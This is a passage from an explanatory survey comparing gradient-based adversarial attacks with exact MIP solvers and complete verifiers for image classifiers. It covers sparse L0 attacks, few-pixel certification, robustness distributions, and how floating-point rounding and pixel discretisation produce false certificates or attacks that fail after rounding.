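|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 49 | 48 | 90 | 800 | 460 | 4.1 s |
| FMN | 29 | 24 | 26 | 52 | 12 | 0.7 s |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19 | 89 | 16 | 34 | 7 | 232 s |
| σ-zero | 16 | 9 | 11 | 32 | 5 | 1.2 s |

EAD's counts may be large because a small L1 distance does not guarantee few changed pixels, although a poor search could also produce them. On the second MNIST network, the best earlier attack, Brendel-Bethge with its usual starting point, had a median of 18 changed pixels. σ-zero reached 9, so the earlier figure was at least twice the true median. σ-zero's figures might also be too high, and no exact counts are available for networks of this size to check them.

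On that MNIST network, an attack without gradients also beat attacks that use them, which Athalye and colleagues described as a warning sign. Cinà and colleagues found that, with a budget of 24 pixels, three fixed-budget gradient attacks succeeded on 62% to 68% of the images, while Sparse-RS, a random search, succeeded on 98.9%. The network's gradients probably misled those three attacks, but σ-zero, a gradient attack with a better objective, succeeded on 98.1%.

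SparseFool's results vary even more between studies. It changed a median of 469 pixels on Cinà and colleagues' first MNIST network, while Modas and colleagues reported about 13 on theirs. The networks differ, and only Cinà and colleagues' was trained to resist attacks, but the implementation or its settings may also explain part of the gap.

### Pixels or input values

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 input values, because each pixel has three colour channels. Cinà and colleagues count values, so changing all three channels of a pixel counts as three changes. A MIP counts the same way if it gives each channel of each pixel its own 0-1 variable. Whether a comparison counts pixels or values affects which attack looks best.

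*Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by the number of input values they changed. The median was 8 for Brendel-Bethge, 11 for VFGA and 30 for Sparse-RS. VFGA, which the paper introduced, uses the gradient to choose an input value and then tries random changes to it. Sparse-RS changed nearly four times as many values as Brendel-Bethge, but the gap is smaller when counted in pixels. Sparse-RS chooses whole pixels, so its 30 values lie in only 10 pixels, while Brendel-Bethge's 8 values could lie in three to eight.

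The comparison puts Sparse-RS at another disadvantage. Sparse-RS needs a fixed pixel budget, and Césaire and colleagues gave it the smallest budget at which it succeeded on every image. The hardest image therefore set the pixel count for all the others, while the other attacks could change fewer pixels on easy images. Césaire and colleagues left out Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack because they expected it to perform much like the Brendel-Bethge attack.

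### The "exact penalty" method

Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, also produce sparse adversarial examples. "Exact" in the title describes the penalty function; the attack itself is not exact. They rewrite the count of changed pixels using extra variables and constraints, then replace the constraints with a penalty. The penalty is exact because, once its weight exceeds some finite value, every minimum of the constrained problem is also a minimum of the penalised one.

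Kanzow and Weiß use gradient-based methods that search for a stationary point, where no small step gives an improvement. Such a point may be far from the global minimum. Kanzow and Weiß also replace the requirement that the image be misclassified with a loss that they describe as a heuristic.

Kanzow and Weiß attacked 100 MNIST images on a convolutional network with 99.22% test accuracy. Two of their gradient-based methods worked on the same penalised problem, but one changed about 11 pixels on average and the other about 29. Two exact attacks on that problem would have returned the same count. A simpler method without the penalty changed about 17 pixels. Kanzow and Weiß compare their approach with a MIP solver only for choosing investment portfolios.

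### Proofs against few-pixel attacks

A verifier could certify an image against changes to any five pixels by checking all 2.4 trillion sets of five. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) explains how Calzone, a verifier from 2023, needs far fewer checks. If a network's classification stays the same whatever values a group of 34 pixels takes, it also stays the same when only five of those pixels change. Calzone therefore looks for larger groups of pixels such that every set of five lies within at least one group.

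For example, if an attack can change two of seven pixels, A to G, it has 21 pairs to choose from. Seven blocks of three pixels contain all of these pairs: ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG and ACG.

A fast verifier on a graphics card tries to certify each block. It uses a linear relaxation, so it can fail on a block that is safe. When it fails, Calzone splits the block into smaller ones. If a block has shrunk to the size of the budget and the fast verifier still fails, a MIP solver determines whether the block is safe. The result is exact if the run finishes, but at a budget of five pixels Calzone often hit its limit of five hours per image.

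Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, uses blocks of different sizes, which lets it cover all the sets with fewer blocks. In one run they report, on an MNIST image and a fully connected network with six layers of 200 units, a budget of four pixels gave 15.6 billion sets. CoVerD covered them with 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels each. It called the fast verifier 659,326 times, including calls on smaller blocks it created along the way, and never needed the MIP solver. The run took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards.

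On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone when an attack could change up to four pixels, and 5.1 times as fast when it could change up to five. Shapira and colleagues also tested CoVerD on harder cases with limits of five and six pixels, and it finished 73% of them within five hours. It certified some images against six-pixel attacks in less than 42 minutes.

Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, includes the number of changed pixels in its bounds. It computes a linear function of the pixels that is never above the true margin on the allowed images, then works out how far changing a given number of pixels can lower that function. Because the function is linear, this only requires adding up the largest contributions. In the original four-pixel example, changing one pixel can lower the margin by at most 0.6, so FocusBranch certifies a budget of one. Changing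 two pixels can lower it by 1.1, so FocusBranch can't certify a budget of two.

On a real network the linear function may be far below the true margin, so FocusBranch branches. It can assume that a particular pixel changes, which tightens the bound. If the bound is then positive, this rules out all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that include that pixel. FocusBranch can also split the problem into blocks, as CoVerD does, and it samples both kinds of branching beforehand to estimate which will be faster. If it has specified every pixel that changes and the bound is still not positive, it calls a MIP solver.

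Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch at a budget of five pixels on 740 cases that an attack had failed to break, with a limit of 30 minutes each. FocusBranch certified 641, an improved version of CoVerD certified 375, and the original CoVerD certified 100. FocusBranch is slower at finding adversarial examples because it explores many shallow branches before it reaches the MIP solver, so they recommend running an attack first.

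### Checking σ-zero against the proofs

None of these groups reports a direct comparison of an exact L0 attack and a gradient L0 attack on the same images. Deng and colleagues come closest. They ran σ-zero, a gradient attack, first only to reduce the verifier's workload, but their counts are enough to estimate how many vulnerable images σ-zero missed.

The eleven networks classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing and have between 384 and 4,504 units. Deng and colleagues used 100 images for each network, and 1,058 of the 1,100 cases were correctly classified. A case is unresolved if σ-zero did not break it and FocusBranch did not certify it. The lower end of each range in the last column assumes that all unresolved cases are vulnerable.

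| Pixel budget | Broken by σ-zero | Certified | Unresolved | σ-zero's share of vulnerable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 95–100% |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 76–100% |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 60–100% |

Many of σ-zero's examples change the fewest pixels possible. σ-zero broke 91 cases with four pixels that it could not break with three. FocusBranch had certified that no three-pixel change could break any of these, so four is the exact minimum. σ-zero first broke another 109 cases at five pixels. Because 10 cases were unresolved at four, five is the exact minimum for at least 99 of the 109.

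A gradient attack can therefore solve the L0 problem exactly on many images, even though it works with an approximation of the count. The evidence weakens as the budget grows, because the verifier leaves more cases unresolved. The evidence covers budgets only up to six pixels, while σ-zero changed a median of 9 or 16 pixels on the two MNIST networks that Cinà and colleagues attacked. For images that need that many changes, the proofs cannot show whether σ-zero is close to the minimum.

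Network size is another limit. On an MNIST network with 34,688 units, Deng and colleagues tried only a budget of three pixels, on ten images. They certified eight of the nine images that the network classified correctly, taking 13 minutes each on average.

They also tested one CIFAR-10 network at three pixels and certified four of five candidates. They did not run σ-zero on this network because the attack counts colour channels separately, while the verifier counts whole pixels. This indirect check of a gradient attack therefore covers only greyscale images.

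## Larger networks, where the exact distance cannot be computed

When a solver times out before finding the minimum distortion, researchers report either the interval between the largest certified budget and the distance to the closest adversarial example found, or just the closest example from a pool of attacks, which gives no lower bound. Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed such intervals in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On the small MNIST networks, the intervals were nearly always as narrow as the search allowed. On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, their average width was 0.046, or about 12/255, which is larger than the 8/255 budget the network was trained to withstand.

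### Limits on the accuracy of a whole test set

If some images are neither broken by an attack nor certified as robust, the network's accuracy under the best possible attack is known only to within a range, for example 20% to 60%.

The width of the range doesn't show whether the attacks or the certificates are weak. If a new attack brought accuracy down to 25%, that would show the certificates were nearly tight. Croce and colleagues argue for using powerful attacks even when certificates are available, because otherwise nobody can tell how tight the certificates are.

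Large classifiers often have no useful certificates, so only an upper bound on their true accuracy under attack is available. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes measured accuracy under attack as such a bound, which tightens as attacks get stronger. On an ImageNet classifier with a reported accuracy of 33.38% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack left 27.6%. Its four attacks left 27.7%, 28.4%, 31.0% and 46.8% when run alone. The first two figures are close, but attacks can agree because they fail on the same images, so these results alone don't show that the true accuracy is about 27%, or even that it is above zero.

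### A perfect score without a proof

*AttackBench* rates gradient attacks by an optimality score that uses the second kind of substitute. For each image, it keeps the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool. These distances give a reference curve, which plots the network's accuracy against the budget. The closer an attack's own curve is to this reference, the higher its score.

Suppose every image has a minimum distortion of 1/255. One attack always finds an adversarial example at 3/255, and all the others find one at 4/255. The first attack sets the reference, so it gets a perfect score although its distances are three times too large. If a new attack reaches 2/255, the first attack's score falls even though its results have not changed.

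On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, at an L2 budget of 1.5, PGD would have looked close to optimal if it had been compared only with Carlini-Wagner. But FAB found adversarial examples within that budget for most of the images on which PGD had failed.

A low score is much stronger evidence than a high one, because it means another attack has found closer adversarial examples. A certificate for each image would limit how misleading a high score could be. If the best attack finds an adversarial example at distance 3/255 and a verifier has certified that none exists within 2/255, the attack's distance is at most 50% larger than the true minimum.

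### Robustness distributions

Bosman and colleagues define an image's critical epsilon as the largest budget at which the image is provably safe. In theory this equals the minimum distortion, but they tested a fixed list of budgets, so even a complete search only narrows it to a small interval between two neighbouring budgets. The critical epsilons of many images form the network's robustness distribution.

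Bosman and colleagues' first experiment used 12 fully connected MNIST networks, all with ordinary training, and 200 L-infinity budgets from 0.001 to 0.399. The verifier, a branch-and-bound tool, ran on CPUs with a one-hour limit per query. Binary search is awkward here because query times are unpredictable, so they ran two queries at once, at different budgets. The query at the smaller budget can stop if the verifier certifies the larger one, and the query at the larger budget can stop if the verifier finds an adversarial example at the smaller one. On the training images, this cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, although total processor time rose from 2.8 hours to 3.5.

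The experiment started with 100 training and 100 test images and kept, for each network, the images it classified correctly. This gave 2,301 pairs of an image and a network. A query failed between the largest certified budget and the smallest broken one in only 61 pairs. For the other 97%, the critical epsilon is known to within 0.002.

The whole distribution shows that the ranking of networks can change with the budget, which an evaluation at a single budget would miss. At a budget of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

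Bosman and colleagues also report that the critical epsilons of 11 of the 12 networks follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They base this on a statistical test that did not reject a log-normal distribution on roughly 100 images per network. When they repeated the test on another 400 images for five of the networks, it no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large samples of discrete data. The distribution could also be only approximately log-normal, with 100 images too few to reveal the difference.

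### How the intervals widen

The next experiments added adversarial training, convolutional networks and harder datasets. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on graphics cards for all except the fully connected MNIST networks, again with an hour per query. The table gives some of their results on test images. An interval is "incomplete" if at least one query between its two ends timed out or ran out of memory. An image is "unsolved" if no query at any budget succeeded. DiffAI is a training method that uses proven bounds on the network's behaviour.

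| Data | Network | Training | Incomplete | Unsolved | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | PGD examples | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | Ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | DiffAI | 73% | 0% | 0.006 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | PGD examples | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
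| Traffic signs | Fully connected | Ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs | Fully connected | PGD examples | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | PGD examples | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | Ordinary | 12% | 19% | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | FGSM examples | 3% | 60% | 0.027 |

The narrowest possible interval is 0.002 on MNIST and 0.004 on the other datasets. The averages leave out the unsolved images, about which nothing is known, so they make the CIFAR-10 results look better than they are. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, the percentages correspond to 27 incomplete and 25 unsolved images out of 53, so the search determined the critical epsilon of only one image as precisely as the list of budgets allowed.

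The residual network with ordinary training seems to be an exception, with an average width of about one step. Many of its images probably have adversarial examples so close that the verifier finds them quickly, which can happen even on a network that is hard to certify.

Networks can sometimes be ranked by average minimum distortion even when many intervals are incomplete. On the small convolutional MNIST network, the certified budget averaged 0.149 after DiffAI training and 0.159 after PGD training. Adding the average interval widths gives upper limits of 0.155 and 0.196. The PGD range lies entirely above the DiffAI range, so the PGD-trained network had the larger average minimum distortion on the images tested, even though 98% of its intervals were incomplete. The ordinarily trained version had a range of 0.138 to 0.150, which overlaps slightly with DiffAI's, so those two can't be ranked.

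The upper bounds of these intervals come from the verification queries. Running a pool of gradient attacks first could reduce them with little computation, but raising the lower bounds requires a proof.

Some questions about a network can be answered without the exact distance for every image. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, proposes measuring the budget at which all but a chosen share of images, such as 5%, remain robust. Suppose five of 100 images have adversarial examples at distances just below 0.01, and a verifier certifies the other 95 at 0.01. The 5% margin is then about 0.01, whether those 95 have minimum distortions of 0.02 or 0.2. Certifying them at a small budget is usually much easier than finding their exact minimum distortions.

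Sample size becomes the difficulty, because a few fragile images determine the result. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, or 100 if they assumed a log-normal distribution. Evidence from ordinarily trained MNIST networks supports that assumption, but Bosman and colleagues found that it did not hold for most of their adversarially trained networks. So 100 images may not be enough for the networks where verifying each image takes the most computation.

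### What complete verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives an idea of the largest networks that developers now try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 25 sets of problems, including these four on image classifiers:

| Data | Networks | Parameters | Input values | Which images or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
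| CIFAR-10 | Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Images that PGD did not break and a fast method could not certify |
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Images that a fast method could not certify, about 18% with known adversarial examples |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Similar to CIFAR-100 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

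The competition posed problems on networks of these sizes, but tools cannot necessarily certify those networks at a useful budget. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, and they differ enormously in difficulty. Another set contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two input numbers. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle unless one also knows how much of the input may change.

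The selection of images matters just as much. For the vision transformers, the organisers of that problem set ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts at a budget of 1/255 and removed every image on which the attack succeeded. They also removed the images that a fast verifier could certify, then picked 100 of the rest for each network. These are hard cases, so a tool that settled half of them could settle a much larger share of the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The same applies to the images on which Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack.

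The competition's scores don't show the share of problems solved either. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100. As with the optimality score in *AttackBench*, a perfect score means that no competitor did better, and many problems may still be unsolved.

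The competition's time limits are short because the limits for all the problems in one set may total at most six hours. The limit for the residual networks and vision transformers was 100 seconds per image, compared with an hour per query in Bosman and colleagues' experiments. A time-out is therefore weak evidence that a problem could not be solved with more time.

α,β-CROWN took first place in 2025, and its developers use a mixed-integer program only for smaller networks. The MIP solvers behind most of the exact distances in the earlier comparisons are thus no longer the main tool once networks get large.

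Size is only one of the things that make verification hard. For the same competition, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable. The new network computes the same function, so every image keeps its minimum distortion, but a proof becomes harder to find. A long solving time can therefore result from how the network is written, and is not by itself evidence of how robust the network is or how well a gradient attack would do.

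### Faster programs for the minimum distortion

A better formulation of the mixed-integer program can also make an exact attack faster. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite mixed-integer programs repeatedly and kept the versions that a solver finished fastest. One of their test problems was to find the smallest L1 change that makes a network choose a given wrong class. The networks had 40 inputs, 160 hidden units and 20 classes, and the solver had 600 seconds per problem.

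| Program | Solved, out of 100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71 | 69.5 s |
| Standard with extra constraints from a language model | 73 | 67.6 s |
| FormuEvo | 86 | 21.4 s |

(The averages are geometric means, adjusted so that very short times don't dominate.)

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the standard program is weaker than what researchers were already using in 2017. The standard program gives each ReLU a single bound M, while the new program uses separate bounds l and u, as Tjeng and colleagues did. The new program also splits each input's change into an increase and a decrease. Yuan and colleagues don't test how much each difference contributes to the improvement.

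Even the improved program left 14 of 100 problems unsolved on a network with 160 hidden units and about a twentieth as many inputs as an MNIST classifier. This is partly because the program sets no perturbation budget, so it can't use the tighter bounds that a small budget allows.

### Do results from small networks carry over?

Some of the findings from small networks probably carry over to larger ones, because PGD follows the same rule on a network of any size. It can still start in the wrong place, overshoot a small adversarial region or lose its gradient. A miss that an exact attack has exposed on MNIST is therefore evidence that PGD may also miss adversarial examples on larger networks.

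Some evidence from larger networks also supports the reassuring results. On the 107,496-unit network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, Zhang and colleagues' gradient attacks missed at most one vulnerable image, though certified training had made that network easier to verify. Many large classifiers are also so vulnerable that an attack finds an adversarial example for every image, which means no solver is needed to check whether it missed any.

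Networks that resist attacks but can't be certified are the difficult case. In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training usually made verification take more computation. On one MNIST network, the number of queries that timed out was 59 times higher after PGD training and 69 times higher after FGSM training. Exact results are scarcest for these networks, where defenders most want to know whether an attack's result is close to the truth.

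Carlini and colleagues had seen the opposite in 2017, when Reluplex finished far more often on their adversarially trained network than on the standard one. They used much smaller networks and a different solver. Whatever the explanation, the effect of adversarial training on solving time did not carry over from that network to the larger ones, which is a reason to be careful with other findings from a single small network.

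The log-normal distribution is a second example. It fit the results for 11 of 12 small networks with ordinary training, but not for most of the adversarially trained ones. This isn't a clean test, because wide intervals may have distorted the shape of the distributions for the adversarially trained networks. It still illustrates how a pattern can hold across a dozen similar networks and depend on what they have in common.

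An image's exact distance on one network is a poor guide to its distance on another, even when the networks are similar in size. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by critical epsilon on each of the 12 MNIST networks and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. An image that is hard to attack on one network may be easy to attack on another, so exact distances computed on a small network are a poor substitute for those on a large one.

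Three pairs of these networks have the same number of layers and differ only in width, which makes them the nearest thing in the study to a test of size alone:

| Layers | Width | Average critical epsilon, test images | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 and 100 | 0.052 and 0.057 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 100 and 200 | 0.063 and 0.067 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 100 and 200 | 0.057 and 0.067 | 0.55 |

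Doubling the width changed the average by 6% to 18% but reordered the images considerably. Averages may therefore be safer to extrapolate than results for single images, at least over small steps in size. We don't know whether this also applies to the error of a gradient attack, because Bosman and colleagues did not measure it on these pairs. Weng and colleagues found a wider gap between Carlini-Wagner and the exact distance on the larger of their two tiny networks, but we can't infer from that whether the gap would keep growing, level off or shrink at the size of a modern image classifier.

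## Rounding errors and pixel values: when an exact answer is wrong

An exact solver works on a mathematical model of the network in which weights, pixels and scores are real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every calculation, and most image files hold only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The solver also rounds its own calculations. It can therefore wrongly certify an image that has an adversarial example within the budget, or return an attack that the deployed network classifies correctly. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an MNIST network with a true adversarial error of 100% at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, for which the verifier MIPVerify reported an error of 4.38%.

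### Where the errors come from

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the usual format for solvers, keeps about 16. Adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ therefore changes nothing, so 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2,020 gives 2,020. Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven digits, and different software libraries add up a layer's inputs in different orders.

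Solvers also allow small violations of their constraints. By default, Gurobi accepts a 0-1 variable that is within 0.00001 of a whole number and a constraint that is off by 0.000001. In Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, the inequality y ≤ u · a keeps a ReLU's output y at zero when the 0-1 variable a is zero, where u is an upper bound on the output. If u is 1,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, a unit that should be off can output 0.01. Tighter bounds reduce this error as well as the solving time.

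A leak like this allows combinations of values that no image can produce, so it tends to create false attacks. False certificates arise when rounding rules out a real attack.

### A network built to mislead the solver

Zombori and colleagues started with a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. An early unit outputs B = 1 when x is at most 0.5 and less than 1 when x is larger. The next unit computes

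C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. If x is at most 0.5, C is 1 and the network chooses class one. Above 0.5, C drops to zero almost at once and the network chooses class two.

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right result. If a solver adds it before subtracting ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, so C is zero for every x and the network seems to assign every input to class two. Users can't easily control the order, because it depends on the solver's internal methods. Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether the input x = 0.75 had an adversarial example anywhere in the range. One exists, but MIPVerify reported none for all 8,500 versions of the network they tried, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

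They then built this switch into the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs for which Tjeng and colleagues had found an adversarial error of 4.38%. When the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the switch moves the predicted digit up by one. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can always trigger the switch. MIPVerify did not detect the switch and again returned an adversarial error of 4.38%.

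Gradient attacks did better here than the exact one. PGD with 40 steps succeeded on more than 30% of the images and Brendel-Bethge on more than 90%. The switch has no useful gradient, but following the original classifier's gradient happened to brighten the top-left pixel. When Zombori and colleagues changed the trigger to a pattern of nine pixels, both attacks succeeded on less than 3% of the images, as they did on the network without the switch.

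Ordinary training doesn't produce weights of 10¹⁷, but an attacker can disguise them by spreading the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers. Zombori and colleagues defend against this by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This disables the switch about half the time. Otherwise the switch still works but no longer depends on a rounding error. On one such network, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the test images.

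They also applied this noise to the original network, and MIPVerify's answer stayed the same for every test image. The 4.38% that Tjeng and colleagues compared with PGD's result is therefore unlikely to be due to rounding errors.

### False certificates on trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false certificates without changing the weights. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then picked 32 MIPVerify-certified images from each dataset.

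Most certified images have enough margin to absorb a rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until MIPVerify could barely certify it, aiming for a point where darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate. They then used the solver to find an image within the budget with almost the lowest margin. Finally, they randomly changed small patches of that image, by up to 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and kept any change that lowered the margin.

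The experiment ran each of the 64 images through five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library, for a total of 320 cases. The attack broke the certificate in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 25 of 32 images with the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, and on only 6 with another method on the same graphics card. The same certificate can therefore hold for one installation of a network and fail for another.

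Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make each certificate as fragile as possible, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary certificates. CROWN, a less precise verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to certify the borderline cases that the attack needs.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used unaltered MNIST images and adjusted the budget instead. They moved each image towards the decision boundary in steps of 0.00001 until the network misclassified it. They then ran a verifier on the original image with an L2 budget equal to the distance the image had moved. The verifier should never certify the image at that budget, since an adversarial example lies at exactly that distance.

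| Verifier | Network | Images attacked successfully | Wrongly certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP with Gurobi | 100 hidden units, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 | 15.8% |
| MIP with Gurobi | 100 hidden units, only positive hidden weights | 8,406 | 5,108 | 60.8% |
| β-CROWN | One hidden unit, tells 0 from 1 | 2,078 | 53 | 2.6% |

The 15.8% figure applies only when the budget is set to match the distance to a known adversarial example. At a fixed budget such as 0.1, few images would have their nearest adversarial example so close to the limit.

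Some of these certificates may be correct. Jin and colleagues computed the distances in floating point, so an example that seems to be just inside the budget may be just outside it. For linear classifiers, they repeated the attack with a strict upper limit on the true distance, and the highest success rate for any pair of MNIST digits fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not apply the strict test to neural networks.

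Errors of this size hardly affect the average distances in earlier comparisons. One grey level, 1/255, is about 400 times Jin and colleagues' step and 20,000 times Jia and Rinard's pixel changes. The errors matter when someone relies on a certificate as proof, particularly if an attacker can choose the image or supply the network.

Both groups warn that certifying a slightly larger budget than needed may not be enough, because no fixed allowance is safe for every network. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier, with inputs in the billions, that had adversarial examples more than 0.1 inside the certified distance. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate to zero.

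For neural networks, such a calculation must also account for rounding in the deployed software, so changing the software could invalidate the certificate. Jia and Rinard point out that binarised networks avoid this problem because their sums involve whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order.

### Attacks that disappear when pixels are rounded

The nearest adversarial example lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. In the one-ReLU network described earlier, it is at x = −5/6. Rounding this to −0.8333 raises the margin to 0.00006, and the classifier is correct again.

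Suppose x can change only in steps of 1/255, like a pixel in an 8-bit image. The boundary is exactly halfway between 212 steps, where the margin is 0.0035, and 213 steps, where it is −0.0035. The nearest adversarial example that an image file could hold is therefore 213 steps away, at a distance of 0.8353 instead of 0.8333.

On large images, rounding can erase the whole attack. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly across the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet picture changes each value by only 0.0013. This is less than half a grey level, so rounding restores the original picture.

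In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2019) measured this loss for 20 published attack and verification tools. They ran each tool with its default settings, rounded its adversarial examples to whole-number pixel values and classified them again. The table gives the share of images with an adversarial example before and after rounding, for tools that appear elsewhere in the comparisons.

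| Tool | Data | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| Planet | MNIST | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | MNIST | 42% | 0% |

(Duan and colleagues list 20 images for Planet, but 46% of 20 is not a whole number, so that figure may count something else.)

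The tools attacked different networks, so the table can't be used to rank them. But the attacks that minimise distance lost most of their examples to rounding, while the fixed-budget attacks lost almost none. BIM moves pixels in whole grey levels. FGSM used a budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels, and lost a small share of its examples. It lost none when Duan and colleagues changed the budget to 76/255.

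Foolbox, a library of attacks, has a version of BIM that adds a binary search for the point where the line back to the original image crosses the boundary. Rounding destroyed 90% of BIM's examples with this search and none without it. BIM searched in the same direction both times, so stopping at the boundary caused the loss.

MIPVerify's examples came from 100 images in the tool's introductory demonstration, and none remained adversarial after rounding. If rounding moved images across the boundary at random, about half should have remained adversarial. That none did suggests a systematic effect. Rounding may tend to undo small changes, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

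Carlini and Wagner had noticed on MNIST that rounding could undo an attack, and described the effect there as slight. To fix it, they started from the rounded image and changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again. Duan and colleagues found that more Carlini-Wagner examples also still worked after rounding if the attack required the wrong class to win by a larger margin, though this made the perturbations larger.

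A certificate that covers every real-valued image within the budget also covers the 8-bit images, whose pixel values are whole numbers. But if the solver finds an adversarial example, there may still be no 8-bit example within the budget. For 8-bit images, the solver's minimum distortion is therefore a lower bound, and its adversarial error is an upper bound. Gaps of less than 1/255 between heuristic and exact distances, like many of those Marro and Lombardi found, may not exist for stored images.

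A MIP can be exact for 8-bit images if it gives each pixel an integer variable. On MNIST this adds as many as 784 variables, which may make the solver much slower.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to detect because most test problems don't come with the right answer. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), which introduced SoundnessBench, notes that if no existing tool finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether a certificate is sound. SoundnessBench addresses this by planting adversarial examples in its test problems.

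Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks that they could prove robust without running the verifiers under test. One design uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs γ + s and γ − s, where γ is a positive constant and s depends on the image. The inputs add up to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the true class's score. Every other class scores zero, so the margin is at least γ for every image. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately may allow both outputs to be zero, which makes the proof hard to find.

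In another design, Troxell and colleagues use a mixed-integer program with Tjeng and colleagues' encoding to compute the exact minimum L-infinity distortion of small networks. These networks have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The solver runs once for each wrong class, and the smallest distance it finds is the minimum distortion. Troxell and colleagues then set the perturbation budget to between 50% and 99.99% of that distance, so the correct answer is always "robust".

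They ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems from all their designs, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Verifier | Certified | False attack | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

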